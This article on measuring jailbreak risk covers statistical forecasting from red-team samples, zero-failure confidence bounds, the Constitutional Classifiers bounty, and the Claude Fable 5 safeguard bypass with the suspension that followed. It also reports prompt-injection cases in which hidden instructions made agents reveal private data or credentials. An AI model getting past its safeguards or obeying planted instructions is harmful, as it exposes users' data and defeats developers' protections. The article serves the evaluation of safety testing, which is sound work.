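Even without seeing a single success, a tester can warn the developer that at least one of the next 100,000 prompts will probably work if someone repeats it about 60 times.

To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on four models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler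 method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one bad reply from up to 500,000 prompts, each tried once. Forecasts based on 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. The overall chance of a bad reply could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

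Most of these forecasts were for one exact sentence, but a real attacker would accept many wordings. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real jailbreaking. The researchers collected at least 100 replies to each prompt and searched them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work on more than half of tries. But collecting that many replies is expensive, and a reply can contain the keyword and still be wrong elsewhere.

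Jones and colleagues showed that a small sample can be used to predict a good deal about a larger one from the same source. They didn't use any attacks from after a release. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt, so their formula no longer applies if people read about earlier failures and try something else. The earlier experiment by Che and colleagues used model tampering to predict the success of a private attack. It allowed for a new kind of attack, but that attack also took place in a laboratory.

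### What no successes can show

Red teams often report that nobody succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is then roughly three divided by the number of independent attempts. Ruling out a success rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 straight failures, and after 10,000 attempts without a success the upper limit is about 0.03 per cent.

Even a limit this low allows many successful attacks if there are enough attempts. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, attackers who try ten million times would succeed 3,000 times.

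Kaur calculates how often an unsafe system would produce no failures in a test. The smallest test in the table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. The next smallest is the size of the largest of eight test sets Kaur examined.

| Independent attempts | True rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
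| 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

A clean result is better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If a model's failure rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent, 520 attempts without a failure are about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it hardly helps to decide between them. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and asks developers to state which failure rates their tests could have detected.

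The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true. Testers often write a few hundred basic prompts and then make many versions of each. If 10,000 attempts consist of 400 groups of 25 similar prompts, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 2,900 independent attempts. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 0.03 to about 0.1 per cent, which would allow up to about 10,000 successes in ten million attempts.

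When a skilled red teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, they should be counted as one campaign rather than 100 independent attempts. The result of one campaign can still be strong evidence if the team usually breaks weak systems and rarely breaks strong ones. For instance, a team that breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. If it also breaks 85 per cent of strong systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate these rates, the team has to try its methods on systems whose weaknesses are already known. Kaur finds that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report the results.

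These limits apply only if real attempts resemble the tests. In the example with ten million attempts, suppose 1 per cent use a trick that the testers never tried, and it works one time in ten. The attackers get 10,000 successes from that trick alone, even if the 0.03 per cent limit was correct for everything the testers tried. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

Kaur compared the wording of two standard sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. But those messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the test requests might still resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a collection of real attacks.

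### What happened after two sets of tests

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025, describes filters that Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks. The paper reports that people competing for a cash bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red teaming. When Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public, a participant found one in about a week.

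The success in the public trial doesn't prove that the earlier testing was poor, because two equally skilled groups could have produced both results. Suppose the bounty programme had taken 3,000 hours without a success. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one success per 1,000 hours, and at that rate another 3,000 hours would produce about three. The public trial also wasn't a simple repeat of the bounty programme, because it brought in new people with new ideas and Anthropic had been revising the filters.

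Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a more recent case. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before release, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. By contrast, AISI had found one in every system it had tested up to December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards were cautious enough to sometimes block harmless requests.

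Three days later, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

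Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. At launch, it had said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. On this account, the tests before release correctly indicated that narrow jailbreaks were to be expected, but not a universal one.

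The evidence for that account is limited. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 attacks and also found none, but all of them were static. The pre-release tests also did not predict the suspension, which depended on how officials judged a narrow bypass and the company's reaction to it. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities.

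Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Any comparison of pre-launch tests with attacks after that date would therefore involve two different products.

People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A prompt may get past the model's own refusals without getting past the separate filters. A study's results would depend on whether it counted every public claim as a success or only those the developer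 confirmed.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If independent judges applied such a scale both before and after release, researchers could at least compare the two sets of findings on the same measure.

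Testing has sometimes anticipated a later type of attack. In mid-2025, security researchers showed that instructions hidden in an email or a bug report could make an AI agent reveal private data. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described a criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and got it to reveal its credentials. The researchers had identified the weakness that criminals would later exploit, but a company could not use their demonstrations to estimate how likely it was to become a victim.
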